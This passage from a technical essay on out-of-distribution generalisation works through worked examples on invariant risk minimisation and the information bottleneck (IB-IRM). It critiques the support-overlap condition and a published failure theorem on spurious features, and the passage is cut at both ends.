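They confirmed this on handwritten digits with a network that compressed each image to two noisy numbers. As they raised $\beta$, they found only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster for each digit, and a single cluster containing all the images. The collapse into a single cluster happened at a $\beta$ of about 0.45, although the theory predicts 1. Their appendices extend the result to the version of the bottleneck that penalises entropy, and show that it holds approximately when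 the input nearly determines the label. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) addresses the same limitation without disputing it.

The ordinary objective always leads to the same point, but this does no harm for OOD generalisation. That point is the most compressed output that loses no accuracy, which is what IB-IRM is designed to find, and Kolchinsky and colleagues note that the ordinary objective is a robust way to find it. A more important caveat of theirs is that representations that score equally well on the bottleneck objective can differ greatly in usefulness.

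The two-bit model shows how this affects spurious features. If a further layer of the network rounds the score of the classifier with weights 1 and 0.9 to 0 or 1, the output matches the label in training. Its entropy is one bit, and both its entropy and its variance equal those of a classifier that ignores the spurious bit. The rounded classifier is still wrong on the new input $(1,-1)$. The proof of Theorem 4 avoids this problem because a linear output retains the noise that the spurious features add. A deep network can remove that noise, so the theorem gives no guarantee for networks that apply a threshold before the layer whose entropy they minimise.

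For nonlinear data, Ahuja and colleagues suggest first recovering the hidden features from the input and then applying the linear method to them. Recovering the features is an open problem, and the existing methods need strong assumptions about how the features depend on one another.

### Other ways to combine the two principles

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, expressed both principles as mutual information. With $D$ as the identity of the environment and $Z = \Phi(X)$ as the representation, they maximise

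$$I(Z;Y) - \lambda\, I(Y;D\mid Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The middle term measures how much knowing the environment helps predict the label once the representation $Z$ is known. It is zero exactly when the label has the same distribution given $Z$ in every environment.

Mutual information is hard to compute for large networks, so Li and colleagues use approximations. The encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution for each input, and the method samples the representation from it. The average divergence of these Gaussians from a fixed reference distribution is an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$. For the invariance term, they train two predictors, one that takes only the representation as input and one that also takes the environment. The difference between their losses estimates $I(Y;D\mid Z)$.

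This design avoids two weaknesses of the IB-IRM loss. The predictor receives a noisy representation, so shrinking the representation loses information, and the invariance term allows nonlinear classifiers. But the design replaces hard constraints with weights, which can need careful tuning. In the third small model, the invariant bit carries 0.19 bits of information about the label and $B$ carries 0.39. The invariance term for $B$ is only about 0.014 bits, because error rates of 10% and 20% are not very different. The objective therefore ranks the invariant bit above $B$ only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 14. If $\beta$ exceeds 0.19, an empty representation scores higher than the invariant bit. Li and colleagues use $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 and $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.001. They do not prove a counterpart to Theorem 4 and leave the theory to future work.

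*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) does offer a theorem, for a method called CE-IRM. The method adds to IRM a penalty on $H(Z \mid Y)$, the entropy that remains in the representation once the label is known. The theorem supposes that IRM has already reduced the input to a mixture $aZ_{inv} + bZ_{spu}$, scaled so that $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. It also assumes that the two kinds of feature are independent given the label, and that the invariant features vary less within each class:

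$$h(Z_{inv}\mid Y) < h(Z_{spu}\mid Y).$$

A standard inequality for sums of independent variables then gives

$$h(aZ_{inv} + bZ_{spu}\mid Y) \ge a^2\,h(Z_{inv}\mid Y) + b^2\,h(Z_{spu}\mid Y) \ge h(Z_{inv}\mid Y).$$

The last two quantities are equal only if $b = 0$, so the mixture with the lowest conditional entropy contains no spurious features. The fixed scale prevents the method from lowering the entropy by shrinking the output.

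Neither this theorem nor Theorem 4 implies the other. Ahuja and colleagues let the spurious features depend directly on the invariant ones, even within a class, which CE-IRM excludes, but CE-IRM does not require a linear relation between the two. But CE-IRM's result depends on its assumption about variability, which could easily fail. If every cow stood on the same kind of grass while the cows came in many shapes and poses, the background would vary less than the cows within the class, and by the same argument, CE-IRM would favour the background.

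In practice the two methods are closer than their theorems. CE-IRM uses the identity

$$H(Z\mid Y) = H(Z) + H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y).$$

The last term is constant. The first is the entropy that IB-IRM penalises, and the second measures how badly the representation predicts the label, much as the cross-entropy does. With exact entropies and the best possible classifier, CE-IRM would therefore be IB-IRM with different weights on its terms. Kirsch and colleagues prove the corresponding equivalence for the bottleneck without environments. The equivalence no longer holds when variance replaces entropy, because the variance within classes does not include the distance between them. Kirsch and colleagues also derive a bound based on the variance within each class, which would fit the aim of CE-IRM more closely than the pooled variance it takes from IB-IRM.

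Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly questioned the components of these methods. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably produce invariance and can overfit by relying on spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues had already accepted that criticisms of IRMv1 apply to their own loss, which contains the same penalty. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) examines a different objective, which compresses each class while spreading out the data as a whole. A penalty on pooled variance does nearly the reverse, because it pulls the classes together.

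*DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which a method discards too much. It calls a feature over-invariant when the feature contains only part of the invariant features but predicts the label in training as well as all of them together. Compression can favour such features. If the hump and the shape of the head each suffice to tell camels from cows, a representation of both will usually have higher entropy than one of the hump alone, so compression may discard the head shape. The classifier may then fail on a photograph that hides the hump. This does not contradict Theorem 4. If the hump was never hidden in training, such a photograph takes the invariant features outside their training support, which the overlap condition rules out.

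## The case that support overlap is stronger than needed

The overlap condition also excludes many test environments in which a classifier would do as well as possible. Deng and Jia therefore argue that it is stronger than OOD generalisation requires, and they propose a weaker condition. They are right in the linear model, and their objection does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns a larger set of test environments. But the weaker condition allows more test environments only because the model is linear, and a learner who does not know the invariant features cannot check it.

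### A condition on classifiers

Deng and Jia illustrate their objection with an example that has one training environment, one test environment and two invariant features. The features occupy different regions of the plane in the two environments, so the support-overlap assumption fails. Yet every linear classifier that uses only the invariant features and makes no errors in the training region also makes none in the test region.

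Classifiers that fit the training data can also all agree outside the training support when there is only a single feature. Suppose that training values from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 6 belong to class 1, and values from −2 to −1 to class 0. The values 3 and 100 are both outside the training support. But any threshold that fits the training data lies between −1 and 1, so it assigns both values to class 1.

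Assumption 8 in their paper states the general condition. Let $\mathcal{E}_{ood}$ be the set of test environments of interest, which may be only a part of $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Let $P^e$ be the joint distribution of the invariant features and the label in environment $e$, and $P^{tr}$ the average of these distributions over the training environments. Write $F(P)$ for the set of linear classifiers on the invariant features that have the lowest error rate under $P$. The assumption is

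$$F(P^{tr}) \subseteq F(P^e) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{ood}.$$

In other words, every classifier on the invariant features that is optimal in training is also optimal in each test environment.

Support overlap implies this. An optimal classifier must agree with the true rule throughout the training support, since any disagreement there would raise its error above $q$. Under overlap, the test values lie inside that support, so the classifier's error on them is also $q$. For continuous features, this holds up to events of probability zero. Deng and Jia state the implication for separable features, but this argument does not use separability.

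The converse fails, as the value 3 shows. A test environment that always produces it satisfies Assumption 8 and violates overlap.

Assumption 8 can also replace overlap in Theorem 4, the guarantee for IB-IRM and IB-ERM. The proof uses overlap only in its last step, for a solution that depends only on the invariant features and has training error $q$. Such a solution belongs to $F(P^{tr})$, so Assumption 8 makes it optimal in every test environment. Deng and Jia use the assumption at the same point in the guarantee for their method, the counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB). Both guarantees need something else to remove the spurious features first, because Assumption 8 does not cover classifiers that use them.

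### Where all fitting hyperplanes agree

The four training points from the impossibility argument show how much the weaker condition covers. The points $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ belong to class 1, and $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$ to class 0. As before, the hyperplanes through the origin that classify them correctly have normals $(1,t)$, up to rescaling, with $t$ strictly between −2 and 2.

The score of a new point $(z_1,z_2)$ is $z_1 + t z_2$. As $t$ varies over its range, the lowest score approaches $z_1 - 2|z_2|$ and the highest approaches $z_1 + 2|z_2|$. All the fitting hyperplanes therefore assign the point to class 1 exactly when

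$$|z_2| \le \tfrac{1}{2} z_1,$$

and, apart from the origin itself, to class 0 exactly when $|z_2| \le -\tfrac{1}{2} z_1$. These are two wedges that open to the right and to the left, with the training points on their edges. They extend without limit and cover about 30% of all directions. The point $(10,4)$ is far from the training data but inside the right-hand wedge, since 4 is less than 5. The point $(1,-3)$ is closer to the data but outside both wedges.

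The classifiers in Assumption 8 may also have an intercept $c$, so that the score is $z_1 + t z_2 + c$. Such a classifier fits the four points when $|t| < 2$ and

$$|t| - 2 \;\le\; c \;<\; 2 - |t|.$$

For a given size $s = |t|$, the lowest score at a new point is $z_1 - s|z_2| + s - 2$. This is linear in $s$, so it is nonnegative throughout the range if it is nonnegative at both ends. At $s = 0$ this requires $z_1 \ge 2$, and at $s = 2$ it requires $|z_2| \le \frac{1}{2}z_1$, as before. The right-hand wedge therefore loses its tip, and similarly for the left-hand one.

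| Point | Scores with $t = -1.9$, $0$ and $1.9$, no intercept | Agreement without an intercept | Agreement with an intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10,4)$ | 2.4, 10, 17.6 | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| $(-6,2)$ | −9.8, −6, −2.2 | Class 0 | Class 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | 1, 1, 1 | Class 1 | None |
| $(3,2)$ | −0.8, 3, 6.8 | None | None |
| $(1,-3)$ | 6.7, 1, −4.7 | None | None |

Correct classification of $(1,0)$ is no longer guaranteed, because the rule "class 1 if the first coordinate is at least 1.5" fits the training data but misclassifies this point.

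For any finite, separable training set, the class 1 region consists of all the points that can be reached by starting at a weighted average of the class 1 training points and moving any distance in directions that lead from a class 0 point to a class 1 point. Every fitting classifier gives the starting point a score of zero or more, because that score is a weighted average of the class 1 points' scores, and each move raises it. Gaps inside a class therefore cause no errors. For example, if the training photographs show calves and old cows, and the features of a three-year-old cow lie on a line between them, every fitting classifier labels the three-year-old correctly.

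However, the region shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. In an example with ten invariant features, the sign of the first feature decides the class, and the 1,024 training points cover every combination of $\pm 2$ for the first feature and $\pm 1$ for each of the others. Without an intercept, the hyperplanes that fit these points all assign the same class only where every other feature is at most half the first in magnitude, which is about 0.6% of all directions. Assumption 8 is then a large relaxation only if the test data differ from the training data in favourable directions, such as by having stronger versions of the same features.

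### Two claims about different test sets

Ahuja and colleagues concluded that support overlap is necessary, while Deng and Jia concluded that it is not, but the two conclusions concern different sets of test environments. Ahuja and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers every environment that the model allows, which Deng and Jia make explicit by restating it with the condition $\mathcal{E}_{ood} = \mathcal{E}_{all}$. Deng and Jia define success relative to chosen sets of training and test environments, so the theorem does not apply when $\mathcal{E}_{ood}$ is smaller than $\mathcal{E}_{all}$.

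For example, if the test environments contain only points inside the two wedges obtained without an intercept, any learner that returns a fitting hyperplane through the origin has error $q$ in all of them. If the test set also contains an environment that always produces $(1,-3)$, the impossibility argument applies again, because fitting hyperplanes classify that point differently.

For four points and a true hyperplane through the origin, the wedges are the exact limit of what any method can guarantee. Support overlap is sufficient but much more restrictive than this limit requires, and Assumption 8 is still slightly stronger than necessary. The true hyperplane in the classification model always passes through the origin, so a learner that uses this fact classifies $(1,0)$ correctly, even though Assumption 8 excludes an environment that produces that point.

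Both conditions are also all-or-nothing, so neither measures how much error a violation causes. If a test environment produces $(1,-3)$ one time in a hundred and points inside the wedges otherwise, Assumption 8 fails, but with $q = 10\%$, a fitting hyperplane through the origin has an error of at most 10.8% in that environment.

### Training data that reach the boundary

The two papers also define separability differently. Ahuja and colleagues require a positive margin, while Deng and Jia require only that no training value lies on the labelling hyperplane. The definitions are equivalent for a finite set of points but not in general, and the impossibility theorem requires the positive margin.

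As noted earlier, when training features are spread evenly over a disc centred on the origin, only the true hyperplane, here a line, fits the labels. This remains so if one removes the points on that line, because some training values still come arbitrarily close to it. A learner with unlimited data therefore still finds the line. Under the theorem as Deng and Jia restate it, this would be impossible. The original version does not rule it out, because the disc has no margin.

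Whether losing the margin removes the ambiguity depends on where the classes meet. Suppose class 1 fills the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, class 0 fills its mirror image, and both exclude the origin. The classes come arbitrarily close at the origin, which forces the intercept to be zero and restores the tips of the wedges. But every normal $(1,t)$ with $t$ between −2 and 2 still fits, so $(1,-3)$ remains ambiguous. If the classes also met at $(0,3)$, the boundary would have to pass through that point, and only the normal $(1,0)$ would remain. With $m$ features, determining a hyperplane through the origin requires contact of this kind in $m-1$ independent directions.

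Borderline examples are therefore the most useful for extrapolation, and a dataset of clear-cut cows and camels contains few of them. Any finite sample also leaves a range of lines that fit it. For 1,000 noise-free points drawn from the disc, the fitting lines through the origin would span about 0.36 degrees on average, compared with 127 degrees for the four points. A test point almost exactly along the boundary could still fall between two of these lines.

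### How much the weaker condition gains

Ahuja and colleagues prove that, under overlap, every hyperplane on the invariant features that fits the training data is optimal in the test environments. Deng and Jia assume this conclusion in their Assumption 8. For a learner that has already found the invariant features, this is close to assuming success. The assumption is still useful because it isolates what the last step of the proof requires and shows that overlap is only one way to provide it. But overlap describes the data, so someone who knows the task can at least discuss whether it holds, for example by asking whether a camera at a new site will photograph any new species. It is much harder to judge directly whether all the optimal classifiers in an unknown feature space will remain optimal.

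The two conditions also become equivalent without linearity. Suppose $F(P)$ contained every classifier with the lowest error, not only the linear ones. One could then reverse the true rule's answer at any single value outside the training support and still have an optimal training classifier. Assumption 8 would therefore hold only if the test support lay inside the training support, which is the overlap condition. Similarly, in Christiansen and colleagues' rule for regression, a learner can extrapolate only as far as the training support determines the function.

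Neural networks lie between these two extremes. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* examines networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Along any straight line away from the origin, the output of such a network soon becomes linear. The networks therefore fail to extrapolate most nonlinear functions, but they can provably learn a linear one if the training data are diverse enough. This partly supports a linear analysis of behaviour far from the data. However, the result concerns numerical targets, and two networks that fit the same class labels may become linear in different ways. Deng and Jia limit their guarantee to linear representations and linear classifiers.

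Checking the condition would be easy if the invariant features were known and the labels had no noise. A new point is ambiguous if some hyperplane that fits the training data puts it in class 1 and another puts it in class 0. Searching for each hyperplane is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently, and neither search needs the new point's label.

A version of this check works on the raw inputs. The mixing matrix $S$ is invertible, so the linear classifiers on the input are the same as those on the joint features. If every linear classifier that fits the training data gives a new input the same label, that label is correct, even if some of those classifiers rely on the background. But requiring this agreement is much stronger than Assumption 8. If the training photographs show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, a classifier that uses only shape and one that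 uses only the background both fit, and they disagree about a cow on sand. The check is almost useless when there are fewer training images than pixels, because linear classifiers that fit the training data can then give either class to any image that is not a weighted sum of training images.

### Whether images satisfy overlap

Support overlap has the same problem because it also concerns unobserved features. Overlap is plausible for some datasets. Ahuja and colleagues use photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at four sites in the American Southwest. Every site has the same ten categories, nine for kinds of animal and one for no animal, and the background at each site changes only with the light and vegetation. A bobcat at a new site probably looks much like bobcats at the others. In their coloured-digit datasets, the training and test digits come from the same collection, so the shapes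 overlap almost by construction. Success on such data therefore cannot show what happens when overlap fails.

Exact overlap is much less plausible for a detailed description of shape, because each combination of features counts as a separate value. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether an animal has horns or is lying down, have more than a million combinations. A dataset of 100,000 images can contain at most about a tenth of them. Many combinations never occur in nature, but overlap fails if the test set contains even one that is absent from the training environments.

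A finite sample cannot establish what the support is. If a feature value appears in none of 10,000 independent training images, its frequency could still be as high as 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. A value with a frequency of one in a million satisfies the overlap condition, but a sample of this size has a 99% chance of containing no example of it. For a model trained on that sample, such a value is hardly different from one outside the support. In practice, how common a value is in training matters more than whether its probability is exactly zero.

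In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) study changes in these frequencies. They use the term *invariant covariate shift* for cases where the distribution of the invariant features differs between environments but the label depends on those features in the same way. For example, the proportion of smokers may differ between hospitals while smoking affects the risk of lung cancer equally in all of them.

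Methods that look for a predictor with the same risk in every environment can fail under such shifts. Suppose a predictor based only on invariant features has an error of 30% for smokers and 10% for other patients. Its error is 14% at a hospital where 20% of patients smoke and 22% at one where 60% smoke. A method that requires equal risks would reject this predictor even with unlimited data. IRM does find the right predictor with unlimited data in the cases that Wong and colleagues consider, but it performs poorly on limited samples.

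Their solution is to compare weighted risks. For two environments $i$ and $j$, they choose weights that depend on the invariant features and satisfy

$$\alpha(x_{inv})\,p_i(x_{inv}) = \beta(x_{inv})\,p_j(x_{inv}),$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the densities of those features. One choice is to weight each example by the density of its features in the other environment. At the first hospital the weighted error is then $0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.068$, and the same calculation at the second also gives 0.068. For linear regression, they prove that a predictor with equal weighted risks puts no weight on the spurious features, provided that there are more environments than spurious features and that the environments are in general position.

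The weighting method still needs some overlap between training environments. If the weights are a ratio of two densities, the numerator's support must lie inside the denominator's. Weighting by the other environment's density avoids dividing by zero, but if two environments share no values, all the weights are zero and every predictor passes the test. General position rules out this case. The method also gives a classifier no information about values that appear in none of the training environments.

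The method provides something close to a check on overlap, because it learns the density of the invariant features along with the predictor. Wong and colleagues report that these densities indicate when a test input has invariant features that were rare in training. However, this warning depends on the method having learned the right features. If it has wrongly learned the background as an invariant feature, an unfamiliar animal on ordinary grass will be assigned a high density and trigger no warning.

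### Structure in place of overlap

*Engression* (2023) points out that much of the earlier theory on distribution shift bounded the ratio of the test density to the training density, which also assumes overlap because the ratio can be finite only if the test support lies inside the training support. More recent work allows test inputs outside the training support and instead assumes more about the function or the data.

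Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, consider functions that are sums of separate parts,

$$f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

where each $f_i$ may be any function of its own feature or group of features. The distribution of each feature changes little between training and test, but their joint distribution may change much more. They prove that such models can extrapolate if the covariance matrix of the features is well-conditioned, which means roughly that no feature is close to being redundant given the others. Without further assumptions about the shift, even a neural network with two layers has no guarantee outside the training support.

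In a small example, each of two features is low or high. The target is 3 when both are low, 5 when only the first is high and 4 when only the second is high. Raising the first feature therefore adds 2 and raising the second adds 1, so the target must be 6 when both are high, a combination absent from training. If the two features had always been high or low together, the data would show that raising both adds 3, but not how much each contributes. The covariance condition excludes this kind of redundancy.

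The same reasoning often fails with class labels, because the labels give only the signs of the scores. The score of the new combination is still the sum of the two mixed scores minus the score of the low pair. If all three training combinations belong to class 1, the new score can be negative or positive. It is −1 if each mixed pair scores 1 and the low pair scores 3, and 5 if each mixed pair scores 3 and the low pair scores 1. If the low pair belongs to class 0 and the mixed pairs to class 1, however, the new score must be positive. An additive structure therefore enlarges the region of agreement but does not remove the difference between regression and classification.

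*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) also studies regression with an additive model, with two inputs. When the functions of the first input come from a simpler class than those of the second, the test error can be less sensitive to changes in how the inputs combine, including new combinations, than to changes in the second input alone.

For classification, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, put the additive structure into the distribution of the inputs. Each image has several attributes $z = (z_1,\dots,z_m)$, such as the kind of bird and the background, and its density given the attributes is

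$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{C(z)}\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^m E_i(x,z_i)\Bigr).$$

Each function $E_i$ depends on the image and one attribute, and $C(z)$ makes the total probability one. The density given the attributes stays the same at test time, but the test data may include combinations of attributes that were absent from training.

Their running example has waterbirds on water and landbirds on both land and water in training, but no waterbirds on land. One can write the missing group as (landbird, land) minus (landbird, water) plus (waterbird, water), because the extra landbirds and the extra water cancel. In the densities, adding becomes multiplying and subtracting becomes dividing:

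$$p(x \mid \text{waterbird, land}) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{landbird, land})\; p(x \mid \text{waterbird, water})}{p(x \mid \text{landbird, water})}.$$

The three groups in the training data therefore determine the fourth. A model that fits the training groups exactly is also right for every combination that is a weighted sum of them, with weights that add up to one. Mahajan and colleagues call this set the *discrete affine hull* and prove that no guarantee is possible outside it. If training contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, every weighted sum would contain equal amounts of waterbird and of water, so none could represent a waterbird on land.

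With twenty yes-or-no attributes, 21 well-chosen combinations are enough to determine the other million or so, because each attribute adds only one independent direction. The method trains a classifier to predict all the attributes together, then adjusts it for the group frequencies expected at test time. This avoids estimating densities of images, which is hard.

This result requires different assumptions. The training images need labels for the background as well as the bird, while IRM requires only a record of which environment each image came from in place of background labels. Every attribute value must still appear in training, so the result covers new combinations of known values but not a new body shape. It helps with new invariant features only if they are combinations of known attributes, such as a new pairing of a familiar neck and a familiar body, and if the data contain labels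 for those parts.

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) studies a more demanding task. The learner has labelled training data and only one or a few unlabelled inputs from outside the training support, such as dogs seen with new camera angles, lighting and backgrounds. The paper gives separate conditions for dense shifts, which affect much of the input, and sparse shifts, which affect little of it. The learner can use the unusual input to help work out what has changed. The guarantees for IRM and IB-IRM do not use test inputs, so they must rule out in advance every new value that could mislead the classifier.

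## When the lowest-entropy predictor relies on spurious features

Support overlap, like the weaker condition that can replace it, helps a learner only once it has stopped using the spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues use the information bottleneck to make the learner stop using them, and their Theorem 4 assumes a particular relation between invariant and spurious features. Deng and Jia show that under other relations the lowest-entropy predictor can rely entirely on spurious features, even when support overlap holds. Their two counterexamples are correct, but the general theorem they derive from them compares the wrong entropies and is false as stated. Their remedy, CSIB, requires a person to label altered inputs. It works on the counterexamples, but the proof of its guarantee has gaps.

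### Three forms of spurious correlation

Deng and Jia distinguish three ways the features may be related in the training environments. The names in the table are descriptive, and the examples are only illustrations.

| Form | Equation in training | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant to spurious | $Z^e_{spu} \leftarrow A Z^e_{inv} + W^e$ | Photographers stand further back from large animals, so body size affects how much landscape is visible |
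| Spurious to invariant | $Z^e_{inv} \leftarrow A Z^e_{spu} + W^e$ | Animals in cold landscapes grow thicker coats |
| Label to spurious | $Z^e_{spu} \leftarrow W^e_1 Y^e + W^e_0(1-Y^e)$ | A website puts a green border around every picture filed under "cow" |

In the two forms with a matrix $A$, the noise $W^e$ is bounded, has mean zero and is not constant. In the label-to-spurious form, the spurious features are $W^e_1$ for class 1 and $W^e_0$ for class 0. The noise may differ between training environments, and the relation may be arbitrary at test time.

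Theorem 4 covers only the invariant-to-spurious form. In that form, a classifier that uses the spurious features also picks up their noise, which raises its entropy. In the spurious-to-invariant form, the noise is in the invariant features, so by the same argument the lowest-entropy classifier relies on the spurious ones.

### A background that never varies within an environment

The counterexample for the spurious-to-invariant form has one invariant feature and one spurious feature, with $Z_{inv} = Z_{spu} + W$. The true class is 1 if the invariant feature is positive and 0 if it is negative.

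| Environment | Spurious feature | Invariant feature | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training $e_1$ | −2 | −3 or −1 | 0 |
| Training $e_2$ | 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Test $e_3$ | 1 | −1 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

Where the table gives two values, they are equally likely. Support overlap holds, because the test values −1 and 3 both occur in training.

A classifier that uses only the sign of the spurious feature assigns the right class to every training input. Its error is therefore $q$, the rate of label noise, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve. Its score is constant within each environment, so its entropy is zero in both. If a classifier gives any weight to the invariant feature, its score takes two values in each environment, so its entropy is one bit. The spurious classifier is therefore the only solution of IB-IRM, apart from changes of scale and threshold.

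In the test environment, the spurious feature is always 1, so this classifier assigns every input to the same class. Half the inputs belong to the other class, so the error is 0.5 whatever the noise rate.

The invariance constraint does not help, even with the cross-entropy in place of the 0-1 loss. No value of the spurious feature occurs in more than one training environment, so the expected label at a given value cannot be compared across environments.

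The failure also does not depend on the new spurious value. If the test environment always had a spurious value of 2, with invariant values of −1 and 3, each feature would stay within its own training support. Only the combination of −1 with 2 would be new, yet the error would still be 0.5.

### A background that reverses

In the counterexample for the label-to-spurious form, the invariant feature is uniform on −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 in every environment, so support overlap holds. The class is again the sign of the invariant feature, with no label noise.

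| Environment | Spurious feature in class 0 | Spurious feature in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training $e_1$ | −1 | 1 |
| Training $e_2$ | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test $e_3$ | 1 | −1 |

The sign of the spurious feature predicts every training label, and a classifier that uses only this feature has a score with one bit of entropy in each environment. An accurate classifier that gives any weight to the invariant feature has six equally likely scores, so its entropy is about 2.58 bits. IB-IRM therefore selects the classifier that uses the spurious feature alone. At test time that feature always has the wrong sign, so the error is 1.

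Even the spurious values −1 and 1 appear in training, and only their pairing with the invariant feature is new, as in a photograph of a cow on sand. This failure is more ordinary than the one in the two-bit model, which required a new spurious value.

The counterexample has no label noise, so it stays within the fully informative case of the 2021 theory. If some labels were wrong and the spurious feature copied the recorded label, the invariant features would be only partially informative. Neither counterexample contradicts Theorem 4, because neither has the invariant-to-spurious form.

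The trainable version of the method penalises variance, which changes the second result but not the first. When the background is constant within each environment, the spurious feature gives every training input the same margin, and a variance penalty favours equal margins. When the background reverses, the spurious margins are 1 and 0.5 and the invariant ones are 2, 3 and 4, so neither feature gives equal margins. With the squared loss, IB-ERM then weights the invariant and spurious features in the ratio 3 to 8, whatever the size of the penalty. At test time this classifier is wrong only when the invariant feature is −2 or 2, so its error is one third, which is lower than the error from minimising the entropy exactly.

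### What the training data leave open

Suppose the two features in the reversing example swapped roles, so that the feature with values ±1 and ±0.5 determined the class and the one with six values was spurious. The training data would be the same, since both features have the right sign on every training input. IB-IRM would therefore return the same classifier as before, but this time it would be correct.

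No method that sees only the training data can succeed in both cases. Preferring low entropy therefore means assuming that the invariant features are simpler than the spurious ones. This assumption is reasonable if the background adds irregular detail to a regular shape, but poor if the animals vary more than their backgrounds.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe a related bet in ordinary training. They model a neural network as a compressor that has to describe both its own rule and the training labels that the rule fails to predict. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected cost is, up to a constant,

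$$L(p) + N\, D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule in bits and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. A short rule about the background wins when data are scarce. If a rule about shape is 2,000 bits longer but saves 0.2 bits per label, it becomes the cheaper one after 10,000 examples. In both of Deng and Jia's counterexamples, however, the spurious rule predicts the training labels perfectly, so the saving is zero and no amount of data makes the network switch.

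A preference for short rules can also protect against spurious features. Marty and colleagues added watermarks to coloured digits, drawing them from a separate bank of patterns for each environment. The watermarks were highly predictive, but using them meant memorising every pattern, so the theory predicts that a network will ignore them until it has enough data to justify the longer rule. As the amount of data changed, their networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. An entropy penalty on the output would not give this protection, because a network that had memorised a thousand watermarks could still reduce them to a single two-valued number with an entropy of one bit.

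*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* reports a similar problem for class-by-class compression. In its model, one feature always equals the label, and an environmental feature disagrees with the label at a rate that varies between environments. If that rate is zero in training, a representation of the environmental feature alone maximises the objective but misclassifies every input once the correlation reverses. Requiring the same coding operator to be optimal in all training environments does not exclude this representation.

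The failure can be almost as bad when every test input could also have occurred in training. With disagreement in 1% of training examples and 99% of test examples, the environmental representation has a test error of 99%, even though its training objective can be close to optimal. But the stable feature scores strictly higher, so an exact optimiser would choose it, whereas in Deng and Jia's examples the exact optimiser chooses the spurious feature.

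### The failure theorem

Deng and Jia generalise their counterexamples in a theorem, which they number 2. It assumes that the invariant features are bounded, strictly separable and satisfy support overlap. It adds two conditions on the training environments:

- a hyperplane in the space of spurious features separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0, across all the environments together;
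- in each environment, the entropy of the invariant features exceeds that of the spurious ones, $H(Z^e_{inv}) > H(Z^e_{spu})$.

By the theorem, IB-IRM, IB-ERM, IRM and ERM all fail, whatever the risk threshold. In the proof, the separating hyperplane allows a classifier that uses only spurious features to make no training errors, so it is optimal in every environment and satisfies the invariance constraint. The entropy condition is then supposed to make the bottleneck select this classifier.

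That last step does not follow. The bottleneck compares the entropies of learned scores, or in Deng and Jia's version of learned representations, and a learner need not use all the invariant features. For example, the training environments could have two independent invariant features, $a$, uniform on $\{-2, 2\}$, and $b$, uniform on $\{-3, -1, 1, 3\}$. The true normal is $(2,1)$, before rescaling to length one, and there is no label noise. The single spurious feature equals $a$ plus independent noise of −0.5 or 0.5.

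The true score $2a + b$ is at least 1 when $a = 2$ and at most −1 when $a = -2$, so the invariant features are strictly separable. The spurious feature is at least 1.5 in class 1 and at most −1.5 in class 0, so it also separates the classes. The invariant features jointly take eight equally likely values and the spurious feature takes four, so their entropies are three bits and two bits respectively. With support overlap at test time, all the conditions of the theorem hold.

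| Score | Training error | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| $2a + b$, the true rule | 0 | 3 bits |
| Spurious feature | 0 | 2 bits |
| $b$ | 50% | 2 bits |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 bit |

An accurate classifier's score has at least one bit of entropy here, because the classes are equally common. Any weight on $b$ or on the spurious feature makes the score vary within a class, which raises the entropy above one bit. With the risk threshold set to zero, $a$ alone is therefore the only solution of IB-ERM and IB-IRM, up to scale and decision threshold. It is correct in every test environment that satisfies support overlap, since the sign of $a$ gives the true class throughout the training support. Both methods succeed where the theorem predicts failure. Their success agrees with Theorem 4, because the spurious feature has the invariant-to-spurious form.

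The theorem's conclusion about ERM and IRM is not affected, since the spurious feature is still one of their solutions. For the bottleneck methods, the argument needs a comparison between scores that fit the training labels:

$$\min_{v\ \text{fits}} \sum_{e} H(v \cdot Z^e_{spu}) \;\le\; \min_{u\ \text{fits}} \sum_{e} H(u \cdot Z^e_{inv}).$$

If this inequality holds, at least one solution gives weight to the spurious features, and if it is strict, every solution does. Both counterexamples satisfy the strict inequality. With only one invariant feature, there is nothing to leave out, so the feature and the score have the same entropy.

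Comparing total entropies can also miss a failure. Suppose the reversing example had a second spurious feature, unrelated to the label and uniform on eight values. The spurious features would then have four bits of entropy in total, more than the invariant feature's 2.58, so the theorem would no longer apply. But the original spurious feature would still predict every training label with one bit, and IB-IRM would still select it.

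The theorem also needs to state that the spurious features can change arbitrarily in the test environments, as its proof assumes. As written, it allows any test environments with support overlap, including copies of the training environments, where a classifier that uses the spurious features makes no errors.

### Many dimensions

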